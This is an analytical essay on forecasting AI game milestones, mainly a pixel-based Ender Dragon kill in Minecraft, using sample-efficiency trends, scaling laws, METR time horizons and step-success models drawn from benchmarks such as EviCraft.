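Leaving poker aside, eight of these game forecasts have outcomes clear enough for a rough count. Four events came sooner than expected: basic competency at Montezuma's Revenge, Agent57's Atari result, an AI that could explain its moves in a game, and the dragon kill through code. Four had not happened by the expected date: a new Montezuma's Revenge record, StarCraft, Angry Birds and the 20-minute Atari test. Even if these were independent draws from all game milestones, the share that arrive early could plausibly be anywhere between 16 and 84 per cent. Eight forecasts are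 too few to support a rule like "add three years to the crowd's date". They do show that misses of several years happen in both directions, which is a reason to doubt forecasts with intervals of only a few months.

More data is available on AI questions in general. Alexander cites an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The crowd beat a simple rule based on past frequencies by 0.88 points on the AI questions and by 1.25 points overall, so its AI forecasts were informative, though less so than its forecasts about other subjects.

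## Can trends and scaling laws date the next milestone?

A forecaster can measure how fast agents have improved and extend the curve instead of asking people for a date. Sample-efficiency trends track, year by year, how much play the best algorithms need to reach a fixed score. Scaling laws relate an agent's performance to its network size, training data and computing power. Some have correctly predicted the results of training runs ten times larger than the runs they were fitted to, at least for quantities that change smoothly. A first diamond or dragon kill is not such a quantity, and neither method can date one without further assumptions.

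### How Dorner measured sample efficiency

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, defined sample efficiency as

sample efficiency = 1 / S

where S is the number of frames an algorithm needs to reach a fixed score. He held the score constant because doubling a score may be easy in one game and hard in another, while needing half as many frames means the same thing everywhere. He did not rerun any algorithms. He read the numbers off the training curves in published papers, noted the best result so far at each publication date, and fitted an exponential curve to these records.

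For Atari, he used the median score over 57 games, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a professional game tester gets 100 per cent. The thresholds were the scores of four older algorithms. He also looked at simulated bodies that learn to walk, run or catch a ball, some of which received only images.

| Task | What the agent receives | Time for sample efficiency to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
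| Atari games | Screen images | 10 to 18 months |
| Simulated bodies | The simulator's data | 5 to 24 months |
| Simulated bodies | Images | 4 to 9 months |

Control from images improved fastest, with an average doubling time of five months. But this trend has the shortest record, because the tasks date only from 2018. Many of the researchers who worked on these tasks were also explicitly trying to use fewer samples.

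### What the doubling times imply

If sample efficiency doubles every d months, a task that now takes N₀ frames will take, after t years,

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(−12t/d)

VPT's reinforcement learning took 16.8 billion frames in 2022. Four years later, the formula gives very different answers depending on the trend:

| Doubling time | Frames needed after four years | Equivalent play at 20 frames a second |
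| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 months (slowest for Atari) | 2.6 billion | 4.2 years |
| 10 months (fastest for Atari) | 603 million | 349 days |
| 5 months (average for control from images) | 22 million | 12.5 days |

To get a date, a forecaster can turn the formula round:

t = (d/12) × log₂(N₀/N)

For a project that can use 100 million frames, the three doubling times imply waits of about 11, 6 and 3 years. The projected dates therefore range from 2025 to 2033, even with the same starting point.

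The doubling times are uncertain. For the hardest of the four Atari thresholds, Dorner estimated 17.8 months with his main method. The estimate fell to 1.2 months when he used only the dates on which the record improved, and rose to 42.6 months when he counted the time without an improvement up to August 2020. The estimates differ so much because the record had changed only once in three years.

Some gains also happen only once. Rainbow, an Atari algorithm, became more than ten times as sample-efficient when researchers only tuned its settings for short training. The curves must eventually flatten. Dorner points out that if the trend for one walking task continued, an agent would learn to walk from a single frame within six and a half years.

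Median Atari scores are a poor guide to progress on sparse-reward tasks in particular. An algorithm can improve its median over 57 games while still scoring nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, and Dorner expected progress on such hard-exploration games to vary even more from task to task. Milestones can also be reached without better sample efficiency. Between 2015 and 2020, the number of frames used per game in the most ambitious Atari projects rose from 200 million to 90 billion, and Dorner attributes roughly half of the progress in scores to this increase.

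### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many small training runs and use to predict a larger one. Most are power laws, y = a × C^b, where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For language models, y is usually the *loss*, a measure of prediction error, which falls smoothly as C grows.

Game scores are less regular. In StarPilot, a simple shooting game, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to get 5 or 10 points, but not much more to get 15 or 20. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore replaced the score with *intrinsic performance*, the least compute with which any model in a family reaches that score. They found that it follows

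I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

where I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of steps of play, and the other symbols are fitted constants. If the network is too small, more play helps little, and if there is too little play, a bigger network helps little.

The formula can estimate how much play a larger network needs to reach a known score. For StarPilot, it implies that even an infinitely wide network would need about half as much play as the largest one the researchers trained. That is still 18 million steps for a score that a person reaches after a few episodes, although people already know how to recognise objects.

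The formula cannot predict when an agent will reach a new level. The intrinsic performance of an agent that finds diamonds is, by definition, the compute needed to find diamonds, which nobody knows until an agent has found some. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge this limit. It disappears only where some ordinary measure of success also changes smoothly.

They found such a measure in CoinRun, where the agent either collects a coin at the end of the level or gets nothing. The ratio of failures to successes, F, follows

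F ∝ I^(−0.40) in easy mode, and F ∝ I^(−0.48) in hard mode

so halving the ratio takes 5.7 or 4.2 times as much compute. This looks like the law a forecaster of sparse-reward milestones would want. But the researchers left out the early part of training, when F was above 0.5, which means that the law covers only agents that already succeed more than two thirds of the time. It describes how a success becomes reliable, and a forecaster waiting for the first success needs the part they left out.

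The same researchers also studied how the length of a task affects the play it requires. In a toy task of labelling handwritten digits, they varied how many later rewards the algorithm credited to each action, from 1 to 256. The play needed grew roughly in a straight line:

steps needed ≈ a + b × h

where h is this horizon. If the rule held in Minecraft, a task with a horizon ten times as long would need at most about ten times the play. However, the toy task involves no exploration, which is what makes Minecraft's rewards so hard to find.

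Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, took another way round irregular scores. They borrowed the Elo rating from chess. Every agent played the same 1,024 game levels, and for each pair of agents, the one with the higher score on a level won that level. The best rating for a given amount of compute followed

Elo = a + b × log₁₀ C

with b = 241 in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax, the game that combines elements of Minecraft and NetHack. An agent with ten times the compute would therefore beat its predecessor on nearly four levels out of five. Average scores predicted larger runs much less well than ratings did, and in Craftax they did not even fit the smaller runs.

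### Scaling laws for imitation and world models

Learning from recordings gives smoother curves, because a network can measure its loss on every recorded action. Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, trained networks to copy AutoAscend, a rule-based bot that plays NetHack. Both the loss L and the average game score R followed simple formulas:

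L = a₁C^(−γ₁) + b₁

R = 1 / (a₂C^(−γ₂) + b₂)

As compute grows, the score approaches a ceiling of 1/b₂. For NetHack, this ceiling was well below the bot's average of about 17,000 points, perhaps because the bot tracks more of the game's history than the networks could. Human players average about 127,000 points.

GPT-6 Astra, a general model that wrote its own harness, won at NetHack in September 2026. A forecaster who extended this curve would never have predicted a win. The curve held for agents that copy AutoAscend, but it contained no information about other ways to play. Tuyls and colleagues also studied only games with fairly frequent rewards, and they doubt that scores would change as smoothly when rewards are very sparse.

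Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, come closest to play from pixels. They used up to 8.6 years of recorded human play from Bleeding Edge, a fast team-fighting game, to train both world models and policies that copy the players. For each they fitted laws of the form

L = c₀C^(−c) + L₀

N_best ∝ C^a

where L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute and N_best is the best number of parameters for a given amount of compute. The exponent a was 0.49 for a world model that divided each image into 256 pieces and 0.62 for one that used 540. For two designs of cloned policy it was 0.32 and 0.66. A forecaster therefore can't take an exponent from one agent and apply it to another, even in the same game.

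The four studies differ in how thoroughly they checked their predictions:

| Study | Range of the fitted runs | Test on larger runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hilton and colleagues | 200 million steps in three simple games, up to 82.6 billion in the battle game Dota 2 | None reported |
| Tuyls and colleagues, NetHack | 200,000 to 200 million parameters, up to 5 × 10¹⁸ operations | Loss almost exactly as predicted, scores slightly better |
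| Pearce and colleagues | Up to roughly 10²⁰ operations | A world model with 894 million parameters and ten times the compute came close to the predicted loss; no such test for cloned policies |
| Zheng and colleagues | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations | Ratings within 45 points at 10¹⁸ operations, about 80 points too high at 10¹⁹ |

The 80-point error means that the predicted agent would have beaten the real one on about 61 per cent of levels, rather than the 50 per cent expected from an exact forecast. That is a good result for a hundredfold extrapolation. The largest Craftax agent also set a record for the game, scoring 54 per cent against a previous best of 20.6 per cent. But it played 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the earlier record holder, and it received symbols rather than images.

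### Why a smooth curve can miss a first success

Elo ratings depend on differences between agents. If killing the dragon were the only source of reward, all agents that never killed it would tie, including one that pressed keys at random. Their ratings would stay the same until the first kill, however much they had learned.

Even with more frequent rewards, a single skill can appear abruptly. Craftax agents trained with 10¹⁴ operations hardly ever entered the dungeon below the starting level, whatever the size of their network. With three times as much compute, they had learned to enter it and had stopped fighting enemies, because they could enter without a fight. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this change explains why a smaller network temporarily overtook a larger one. Their fitted line for ratings begins at 10¹⁵ operations, after the change.

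Loss can also be a misleading measure of how well an agent plays Minecraft. Baker and colleagues found that VPT's loss on the paid players' recordings began to rise after 7 of 30 passes through the training videos, yet the policy did not get noticeably worse at the game. The smallest of their three networks had the highest loss on online videos but played best before further training.

Pearce and colleagues, however, reanalysed the results from NetHack and several Atari games and found correlations between loss and score stronger than −0.94. But the policies in those experiments copied a single skilled program, and the games gave frequent rewards. VPT copied thousands of people with different goals, so the correlation may not hold for it.

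To date a first success from loss, a forecaster needs a second curve, p = f(L), which gives the success rate at each level of loss. Suppose p rises steeply near some threshold L*. Then the compute at which successes start to appear is

C* = [c₀ / (L* − L₀)]^(1/c)

When c is small, a modest error in L* produces a large error in C*. Suppose c = 0.1, so that ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the avoidable loss. If the true gap between L* and L₀ is 20 per cent smaller than the forecaster assumed, the agent needs 9.3 times as much compute as forecast. If the project's compute doubles every year, it reaches the milestone more than three years later than predicted, even though the loss forecast was perfect.

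The threshold is hard to estimate in advance because agents that always fail provide little information about it. If an agent has no successes in 1,000 attempts, its true success rate could still be anything up to about 0.3 per cent, so the failures don't show how close the agent is to a first success.

### Can one trend line fit VPT, DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4?

On Minecraft diamonds, the sample-efficiency trend can be measured only from VPT to DreamerV3, because Dreamer 4 used no practice, which makes S zero and 1/S infinite. VPT practised for 16.8 billion frames and DreamerV3 for 100 million, or 168 times fewer. Their first versions appeared about seven months apart, in June 2022 and January 2023, so the amount of practice halved about every month. That is about ten times as fast as the quickest Atari trend.

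The picture changes when the count includes human play:

| Experience | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice in the game | 233,000 hours | 1,400 hours | None |
| Human play used in training | 72,000 hours | None | 2,541 hours |
| Total | 305,000 hours | 1,400 hours | 2,541 hours |
| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% in 10 minutes | 0.4% in up to 30 minutes | 0.7% in 60 minutes |

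By this count, Dreamer 4 used more experience than DreamerV3. Both ways of counting are valid. Which one matters more depends on whether the main concern is breaking a robot during practice or paying players to make recordings.

The last row of the table is a more serious problem for the trend. Dorner's method compares algorithms at the same level of performance, but VPT's success rate is far higher than those of the other two. A fair comparison would use the number of frames VPT needed to reach a 0.4 per cent success rate, presumably far fewer than 16.8 billion.

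The interfaces also differ. DreamerV3 could break a log almost instantly and craft with one command, so the 100 million steps it took to get diamonds apply to an easier game. For native controls without human recordings, we have only a lower bound on the number of steps needed, because Baker and colleagues' agent with random starting weights never got near a diamond.

DreamerV3 also replaced real practice with computation. For each real step, it trained on 32 stored ones. If each of these started a 15-step imagined sequence, a full run contained about 48 billion imagined steps, nearly three times the number of real frames VPT used, though each imagined step takes much less computation. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports that, in tests on two other tasks, larger networks and more training per real step both reduced the amount of play an agent needed. A fall in sample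 use can therefore come from using more computation rather than from a better algorithm.

Under more similar conditions, progress looks much closer to Dorner's trends. On 30 tasks in three-dimensional mazes, DreamerV3 did better after 100 million frames than two agents from 2018 did after a billion. A tenfold gain over five years or so implies a doubling time of about a year and a half, at the slow end of the Atari range. Even this comparison somewhat favors DreamerV3, because the designers of the older agents were not trying to save frames.

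The formula can't yet be applied to the Ender Dragon because it requires a starting value N₀, the amount of experience an agent has already needed to succeed, and no pixel-based agent has killed the dragon. A forecaster could use the trend to estimate how quickly the required experience will fall after the first kill, but would need another method to predict when that kill will happen.

### Can a general capability index predict game results?

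For vision-language models, training frames in Minecraft are the wrong measure, since most of what these models know comes from elsewhere. A forecaster might instead use a general measure of ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. If x is a model's index value, the simplest forecast of its success rate p at a game task is

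ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × x

The forecaster would fit a and b to existing models, extend the trend in x to future ones, and read off the date when p reaches a useful level.

Forecasting from an index can work only if the interface conditions stay fixed, because the index gives each model a single value, whatever harness it uses. In Su and colleagues' dragon runs, the best memory system widened the gap between the best and worst of three models from 0.3 milestones to 5.7. A forecaster who knew only the models' index values could not have predicted both gaps.

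Training for the game can matter just as much, as it did for the small model in Zhou and colleagues' browser games. An index that measures mostly mathematics, programming and factual knowledge could keep rising while a model's aim and reaction speed barely improve.

For a useful test, researchers would run many older and newer models through one unchanged harness, with the same game clock and time limit, and then predict the next model's result before its release. Su and colleagues' three models are too few, because a line with two fitted constants passes close to almost any three rising points. Even a good fit would predict success only for their interface, which supplies text data, and not for play from pixels.

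## Can success on a long task be predicted from its steps?

A forecaster can predict how often agents will complete a long task by dividing it into steps, estimating how often agents complete each one, and multiplying the results. The method works best for steps that agents already reach in complete runs. Using rates from steps tested separately can make the forecast much too high or much too low, and the method gives no estimate for a step that no agent has tried.

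### How step rates combine

The product model, which gave the odds of collecting five logs in a row, multiplies the steps' success rates: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Each p is measured only on attempts that completed every earlier step. Suppose a task has 24 steps, the number of milestones in Su and colleagues' dragon task. An agent that completes each step 90 per cent of the time completes the whole task only 8 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds 29 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 79 per cent. Steady progress on every step can therefore leave the overall success rate near zero for a long time before it rises sharply. Small errors in the estimated step rate also grow, so a forecaster who puts it at 95 per cent when it is really 90 will predict an overall success rate almost four times the true one.

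Raising the success rate of one step from 20 to 40 per cent doubles the success rate of the whole task, while raising it from 95 to 100 per cent improves the whole task's rate by only about a twentieth. The step with the lowest rate, the *bottleneck*, usually leaves the most room for improvement.

The formula is exact if the rates are right, because it only applies the definition of conditional probability repeatedly. Errors come from using one average rate for every step, or rates measured under other conditions.

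### Constant hazard and METR's time horizon

Many tasks have no clear steps. A forecaster can then assume a constant *hazard*, meaning that the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of the task. Success falls exponentially with the task's length T:

P(T) = e^(−λT) = 2^(−T/h), with h = (ln 2)/λ

Here λ is the failure rate per minute and h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The agent succeeds on a quarter of tasks twice as long as h, 80 per cent of tasks about a third as long as h, and 99 per cent of tasks about a seventieth as long.

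The best-known measure of this kind is the *50% time horizon* of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task on which an agent should succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, however long the agent takes. METR does not assume a constant hazard. It fits a logistic curve, which we can write as

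P(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls. The two curves differ most on long tasks. At ten times the horizon, the constant-hazard formula gives a success rate of 0.1 per cent, while the logistic curve with β = 1 gives 9 per cent.

METR published its latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that it doubled every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile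 of around 40 hours. Her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) explains why by March she considered this forecast much too conservative.

The trend is better established than the horizons themselves. METR's previous task set had 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them. METR called any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on that set, and its new set adds longer tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that different treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

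There is also direct evidence against a constant hazard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get more difficult as the time humans need for them rises from 2 to 30 minutes. If the hazard were constant, an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of three-minute tasks would succeed on only 35 per cent of half-hour ones.

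A median player needs 45 hours for Minecraft's main story, which is close to a work week. But METR's tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so its results don't imply that GPT-6 Astra would kill the dragon half the time. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

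### A horizon measured in puzzle levels

In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a horizon for agents playing games from the screen. They tested agents on 114 levels from six puzzle games, grouped into 16 objectives. In the stricter of two settings, the agent received only screenshots and acted only through clicks, drags and key presses. It had an hour of real time for each objective, including thinking time, and had to solve each level to unlock the next.

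The *50% level horizon* is the largest number of consecutive levels that at least half of an agent's episodes clear, measured on the eight objectives with ten levels each. In the stricter setting, GPT-6 Astra and five other general models reached the maximum of ten, so the measure can't distinguish between them. Another four scored between 2 and 6, and four models specially trained to operate screens scored 0. Levels are also an inconsistent unit of task length. The human player needed 89 clicks or drags for ten levels of one game and 476 for ten levels of another.

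Kimi K3's results show that an average step rate can predict overall success closely while misjudging the chance of success on each objective. The model solved 92.6 per cent of the levels it reached on these eight objectives. At that rate, the product model predicts that it would clear all ten levels 46 per cent of the time, and it did so on four of the eight objectives. Three of those four were easy and one was medium. On the other four it stopped after 0, 3, 3 and 4 levels, solving only 71 per cent of the levels it reached. At that lower rate it would clear all ten levels less than 4 per cent of the time.

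The outcomes of steps are *correlated* when they share a cause, such as an easy or difficult game. Suppose that an agent completes every step in half of all Minecraft worlds, and completes each step 80 per cent of the time in the other half. Its average success rate per step is 90 per cent, but it completes a 24-step task in about half of all attempts, rather than the 8 per cent expected if the steps were independent. The product model allows for this only if the forecaster measures the success rate of each later step in the runs that reach it, since most of those runs are in the easy worlds.

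### What EviCraft measured

*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such rates for Minecraft. Six language models each played ten worlds five times under each of two conditions, for 600 runs in total. The task had 22 milestones, from a log to an activated End portal. Each run lasted 72,000 game ticks, or one hour of game time, on Easy difficulty, and the clock stopped during model inference. Agents that died returned to the same world.

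These agents wrote programs that called ready-made abilities, and they received text as well as any screenshots they asked for, so they are not pixel-based. The study is still useful here because it isolates one handicap of playing from the screen, the inability to see through rock.

- **Condition G (perception-grounded):** the agent and its tools can use a fact about the world only if it is in the agent's line of sight or the agent's own actions reveal it. Sight reaches 64 blocks in every direction, identifies each block correctly and fades from memory after 20 seconds.
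- **Condition L (loaded-state):** the tools can also use everything the game has loaded nearby, including ore behind rock, as Mineflayer's do.

The table gives the estimated chance of reaching the next milestone within 40,000 ticks, or 33 minutes. The number of runs each estimate is based on is in brackets. The sixth model, the smallest, hardly ever made an iron pickaxe.

| Step and condition | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Qwen 3.8 Flash | GLM 5.3 Flash | DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B |
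| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iron pickaxe to diamond, G | 73% (50) | 42% (41) | 31% (45) | 28% (46) | 17% (35) |
| Iron pickaxe to diamond, L | 100% (50) | 82% (50) | 70% (49) | 93% (48) | 58% (48) |
| Diamond pickaxe to obsidian, G | 21% (22) | 16% (14) | 0% (9) | 7% (14) | 0% (4) |
| Diamond pickaxe to obsidian, L | 85% (49) | 65% (45) | 56% (36) | 55% (43) | 45% (28) |

The obsidian estimates under G are very uncertain because few runs got that far. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 52%.

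Yi and colleagues also divided the task into eleven stages to see which ones the conditions affect, and gave DeepSeek v4.1 Flash a fresh start with the necessary supplies in each. In the five stages with nothing hidden to find, it succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts under G and 149 under L. In the five that required finding iron, diamonds, obsidian, a Nether fortress or the End portal, it succeeded in 41 of 150 under G and 125 under L. In the remaining stage, fighting blazes, seeing through walls helped little. The agent succeeded in 2 of 30 attempts under G and 7 under L, and died in all the others.

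Condition G is easier than playing from a real screen. When the researchers limited the agent's view to a 110-degree cone, the share of DeepSeek's runs that reached a diamond fell from 32 to 10 per cent.

### Runs that end before the diamond

A run that makes its iron pickaxe ten minutes before the end has little time to find a diamond. Counting it as a failure would understate the agent's ability, and leaving it out would waste ten minutes of evidence. Yi and colleagues therefore used a *Kaplan–Meier* estimate, a standard method from medical research:

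P(diamond by time t) = 1 − ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

This formula applies the product model to moments instead of milestones. It has one factor for each moment up to t at which at least one run finds a diamond. In each factor, d is the number of runs that find a diamond at that moment, and n is the number still searching just before it. A run stops counting toward n once it reaches its time limit.

For DeepSeek under L, the resulting curve reaches 93 per cent after 33 minutes of searching, but under G it reaches 28 per cent. The method assumes that agents in runs with little time left would have searched as successfully as those in other runs. If agents that are slow to make a pickaxe are also slow to find diamonds, the estimates are too high, especially under G, where agents make pickaxes later.

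Yi and colleagues also gave DeepSeek a second hour under G, which provides a rough test of whether the hazard is constant. A 28 per cent chance in 33 minutes corresponds to a half-life of 70 minutes. At that rate, the share of runs with a diamond should have risen from 32 per cent after one hour to about 60 per cent after two, but it rose only to 46 per cent. Perhaps the runs with diamonds nearby succeeded early, and the remaining runs faced harder searches. The evidence is only suggestive, because a constant hazard at the low end of the 95% interval for the initial rate would predict about 50 per cent.

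All of Kimi K3's puzzle failures in the stricter setting came from running out of time, so its pass rates might be quite different with a two-hour limit.

### Separate tests against complete runs

Because Yi and colleagues tested DeepSeek both in separate stages and in complete runs, we can multiply the stage results and compare.

| Milestone | Condition | Product of the separate stages | Complete runs |
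| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iron pickaxe | G | 50% | 92% |
| Diamond pickaxe | G | 18% | 28% |
| Entering the Nether | G | 5% | 0% |
| Iron pickaxe | L | 100% | 96% |
| Diamond pickaxe | L | 100% | 86% |
| Entering the Nether | L | 61% | 18% |

The product is too low for iron pickaxes under G, mainly because the separate stage ended after ten minutes or at the first death, while an agent in a complete run could try again. It is more than three times too high for entering the Nether under L.

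That second error comes mostly from one step, entering the Nether after obtaining obsidian. In complete runs, only nine of the 25 agents that obtained obsidian entered the Nether, compared with 29 of 30 in the separate stage. The separate stage supplied ten blocks of obsidian and a lighter, while agents in complete runs needed only one block to reach the obsidian milestone. Multiplying the steps' success rates is useful only if agents that reach each milestone have what they need for the next step. The stages also all took place in one world, which may have been easier or harder than the ten worlds of the complete runs.

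### When an early choice spoils a later step

An agent can reach a milestone and still lack supplies it needs later, or have already damaged its chances of finishing. In *LongPuzzleBench*'s Bolt Unscrew, the player moves screws between holes to release wooden boards. Moving a screw without releasing a board uses up one of a few free holes. When none is left, the level is lost, but the game does not tell the player.

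After three moves on one hard level, GPT-5.6 Sol and a known solution had each removed four of the 24 boards and had two free holes left. The solution's next move released three more boards, but in 10 of 12 retries the model filled both holes and got stuck with 20 boards still in place. The number of boards removed in the first three moves did not distinguish the model's attempt from the solution.

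Similarly, a Minecraft agent may dig for cobblestone and leave its crafting table on the surface. This mistake lowers the measured success rate of a later step, but fixing it requires a different choice earlier.

### How much retries change the forecast

As with repeated games of NetHack, an agent that succeeds with probability p on each of n independent tries has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of succeeding at least once. What matters is where the agent has to start again. An agent that loses everything retries the whole task. One that keeps its progress retries only the step it failed, and its chance of finishing is

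P(whole task) = ∏ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

For a task of 24 equally difficult steps, the difference is enormous:

| Success rate per step | One try | Three tries at the whole task | Three tries at each step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 22% | 98% |
| 95% | 29% | 65% | 99.7% |

An ObtainDiamond episode ends at the first death, so an agent that dies can only retry the whole task. The Gemini team's players died 605 times, but their portals, chests and notes survived, so their situation was much closer to the last column.

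Retries may also explain the iron pickaxe results in *EviCraft*. At a success rate of 50 per cent per try, the chance of at least one success is 88 per cent in three independent tries and 94 per cent in four. Complete runs, which had time for about three or four tries, had a success rate of 92 per cent.

But attempts are rarely independent. Zhang and colleagues restarted failed Bolt Unscrew levels from the beginning, with and without a record of the earlier attempt. None of 126 retries by three models succeeded. In the main experiment, with GPT-5.6 Sol, 79 per cent of retries ended in the same dead end as before. The model's summaries listed missed clicks as the cause and never mentioned that the free holes had run out. Retries can still help an agent that changes its plan. When allowed to write code, GPT-6 Astra reached the same dead end in its first five attempts at another level but solved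 the level on the eighth.

METR's software tasks show the same limit. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate was 50 per cent, and the retry formula predicts that it would succeed within four tries on 94 per cent of tasks. The true figure would be about 65 per cent, and more retries could not raise it above about 67 per cent, because GPT-5 always fails on the remaining third. Whenever some cases are harder than others, a forecaster who puts the average success rate into the formula will overestimate the benefit of retrying.

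### Bottlenecks and missing steps

The product model is most useful for finding the bottleneck and estimating what would happen without it. Under G, DeepSeek's clearest bottleneck was the diamond. In complete runs, 92 per cent reached an iron pickaxe, and under L the step from there to a diamond succeeded 93 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives a forecast that 86 per cent of runs would reach a diamond if the agent could see through rock. Yi and colleagues tested almost exactly this by removing only the line-of-sight rule from G, and 86 per cent did. The close match is partly luck, because the L rate covers only 33 minutes of searching. In the same test, the share of runs that obtained obsidian rose from 2 to 46 per cent, but only 14 per cent entered the Nether, which made entering it the next bottleneck.

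A stronger agent can also move the bottleneck to a later step. Kimi K3.1 Pro got a diamond in 72 per cent of its runs under G, but it got obsidian in only 12 per cent and never entered the Nether. A forecaster can use these rates to estimate how a somewhat better model would do at obsidian, but they provide almost no evidence about its chances against a blaze.

Separate stages fill some of these gaps, but only roughly. In the End portal stage, DeepSeek failed all 30 attempts under G, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. The stage also supplied the ender pearls and blaze powder. None of the eleven stages involved collecting pearls, destroying the crystals or fighting the dragon.

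The product is missing a factor for each step like these. The measured steps still set an upper limit, because multiplying by another probability cannot raise the result. If agents complete everything up to the End in 10 per cent of runs, they can kill the dragon in at most 10 per cent under the same conditions, and the true rate could be as low as zero. In Su and colleagues' dragon task, eight of the 24 factors are missing because no main run got past the 16th milestone.

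## How would one forecast an Ender Dragon kill from pixels?

Under the assumptions below, an AI agent playing from screen pixels has an even chance of killing the Ender Dragon by November 2027 if the game may pause while the agent chooses its actions, and by May 2029 under strict rules. This forecast is an illustration. Most of its inputs are judgements, and readers who disagree with one can change it and see how the date changes.

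### Two sets of resolution criteria

The strict version follows the definition of a pixel-based agent used so far. The loose version still requires the agent to see the landscape and its creatures only through the screen, but relaxes most of the other conditions.

| Condition | Strict version | Loose version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent receives | The screen image | The screen image, and text with the player's own position, view direction, health and inventory |
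| Controls | Keyboard and mouse | Keyboard and mouse, or commands that the harness turns into key presses using only the permitted data |
| Clock | Runs at normal speed | May pause while the model thinks |
| World | Random, with no scouting | Random, with no scouting |
| Difficulty | Normal | Any, but fixed for the whole run |
| Human help | The goal and nothing else | A list of steps and general advice, but no scripts that play the game |

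Both versions allow training on recorded human play, several AI players, any number of attempts, and respawning in the same world after a death. A strict win also counts as a loose one, so the strict probability can't be higher than the loose one.

Most disputes would probably come from cases the table leaves open. One is code that the agent writes during the run, which both versions should allow if the code reads only what the agent may read. The blaze-fighting program from Su and colleagues' experiments searches screenshots, which both versions allow, but it also reads the exact tilt of the player's view from the game's data, which only the loose version allows.

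The Gemini team's server restarted six times, and Faldor and colleagues explain that it resumed each time from a save made at most every five minutes. The restarts did no obvious harm, but a reload can bring back a dead player's items, so the criteria should also disqualify a run in which a reload undoes a death or a loss.

The criteria can require a server log showing the advancement "Free the End", which the game records when the dragon dies, along with a complete video and a record of every input. The question resolves based on the date of the kill, provided the evidence appears within three months.

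Other people have written similar rules for easier games. Manifold's *AI wins FTL using screen input and mouse/keyboard before 2027*, a market on a spaceship strategy game, forbids reading the game's internal state, labelling the screen for the agent, and building an AI just for that game. It allows pausing because human players pause too. A challenge from the blogger vjeux, on a chess-like game called Gambonanza, permits only pixels and mouse input and fails the agent if the game exits once. Vjeux may also switch games if strategies for this one get into the models' training data. Such a rule is impossible for Minecraft because every current model's training data already covers the game at length.

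### How long the screen lags behind the code

A forecaster can estimate a base rate from earlier games by measuring the delay between the first success by an agent using game data or code and the first by an agent playing from the screen, though there are very few such games.

| Achievement | First through data or code | First from the screen | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond tools in Minecraft | May 2023 | June 2022 | Screen first, by 11 months |
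| Faster laps than the best human players in the racing game Gran Turismo | August 2020 | June 2024 | 3 years 10 months |
| Beating the world champions at Dota 2 | April 2019 | None known | Over 7 years 7 months |
| Grandmaster rank in StarCraft II | October 2019 | None known | Over 7 years |
| Killing the Ender Dragon | September 2026 | None known | Nearly 3 months so far |

NetHack and Portal don't fit. NetHack's screen is text already, and GPT-6 Astra's Portal run combined screenshots with position data.

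With diamond tools, unlike the other cases, the pixel-based agent came first. VPT crafted a diamond pickaxe from pixels in 2022, and Voyager, an early agent that used a language model to write Mineflayer programs, followed in 2023. In 2022 OpenAI put a great deal of video and computing power into training an agent to play from the screen, while language models were only starting to write usable game code. The delay between interfaces therefore depends on who is trying and with what resources, as well as on which interface is easier. The Gran Turismo agent also received some readings from the car, such as its speed, so it would not have passed a strict pixels-only test either.

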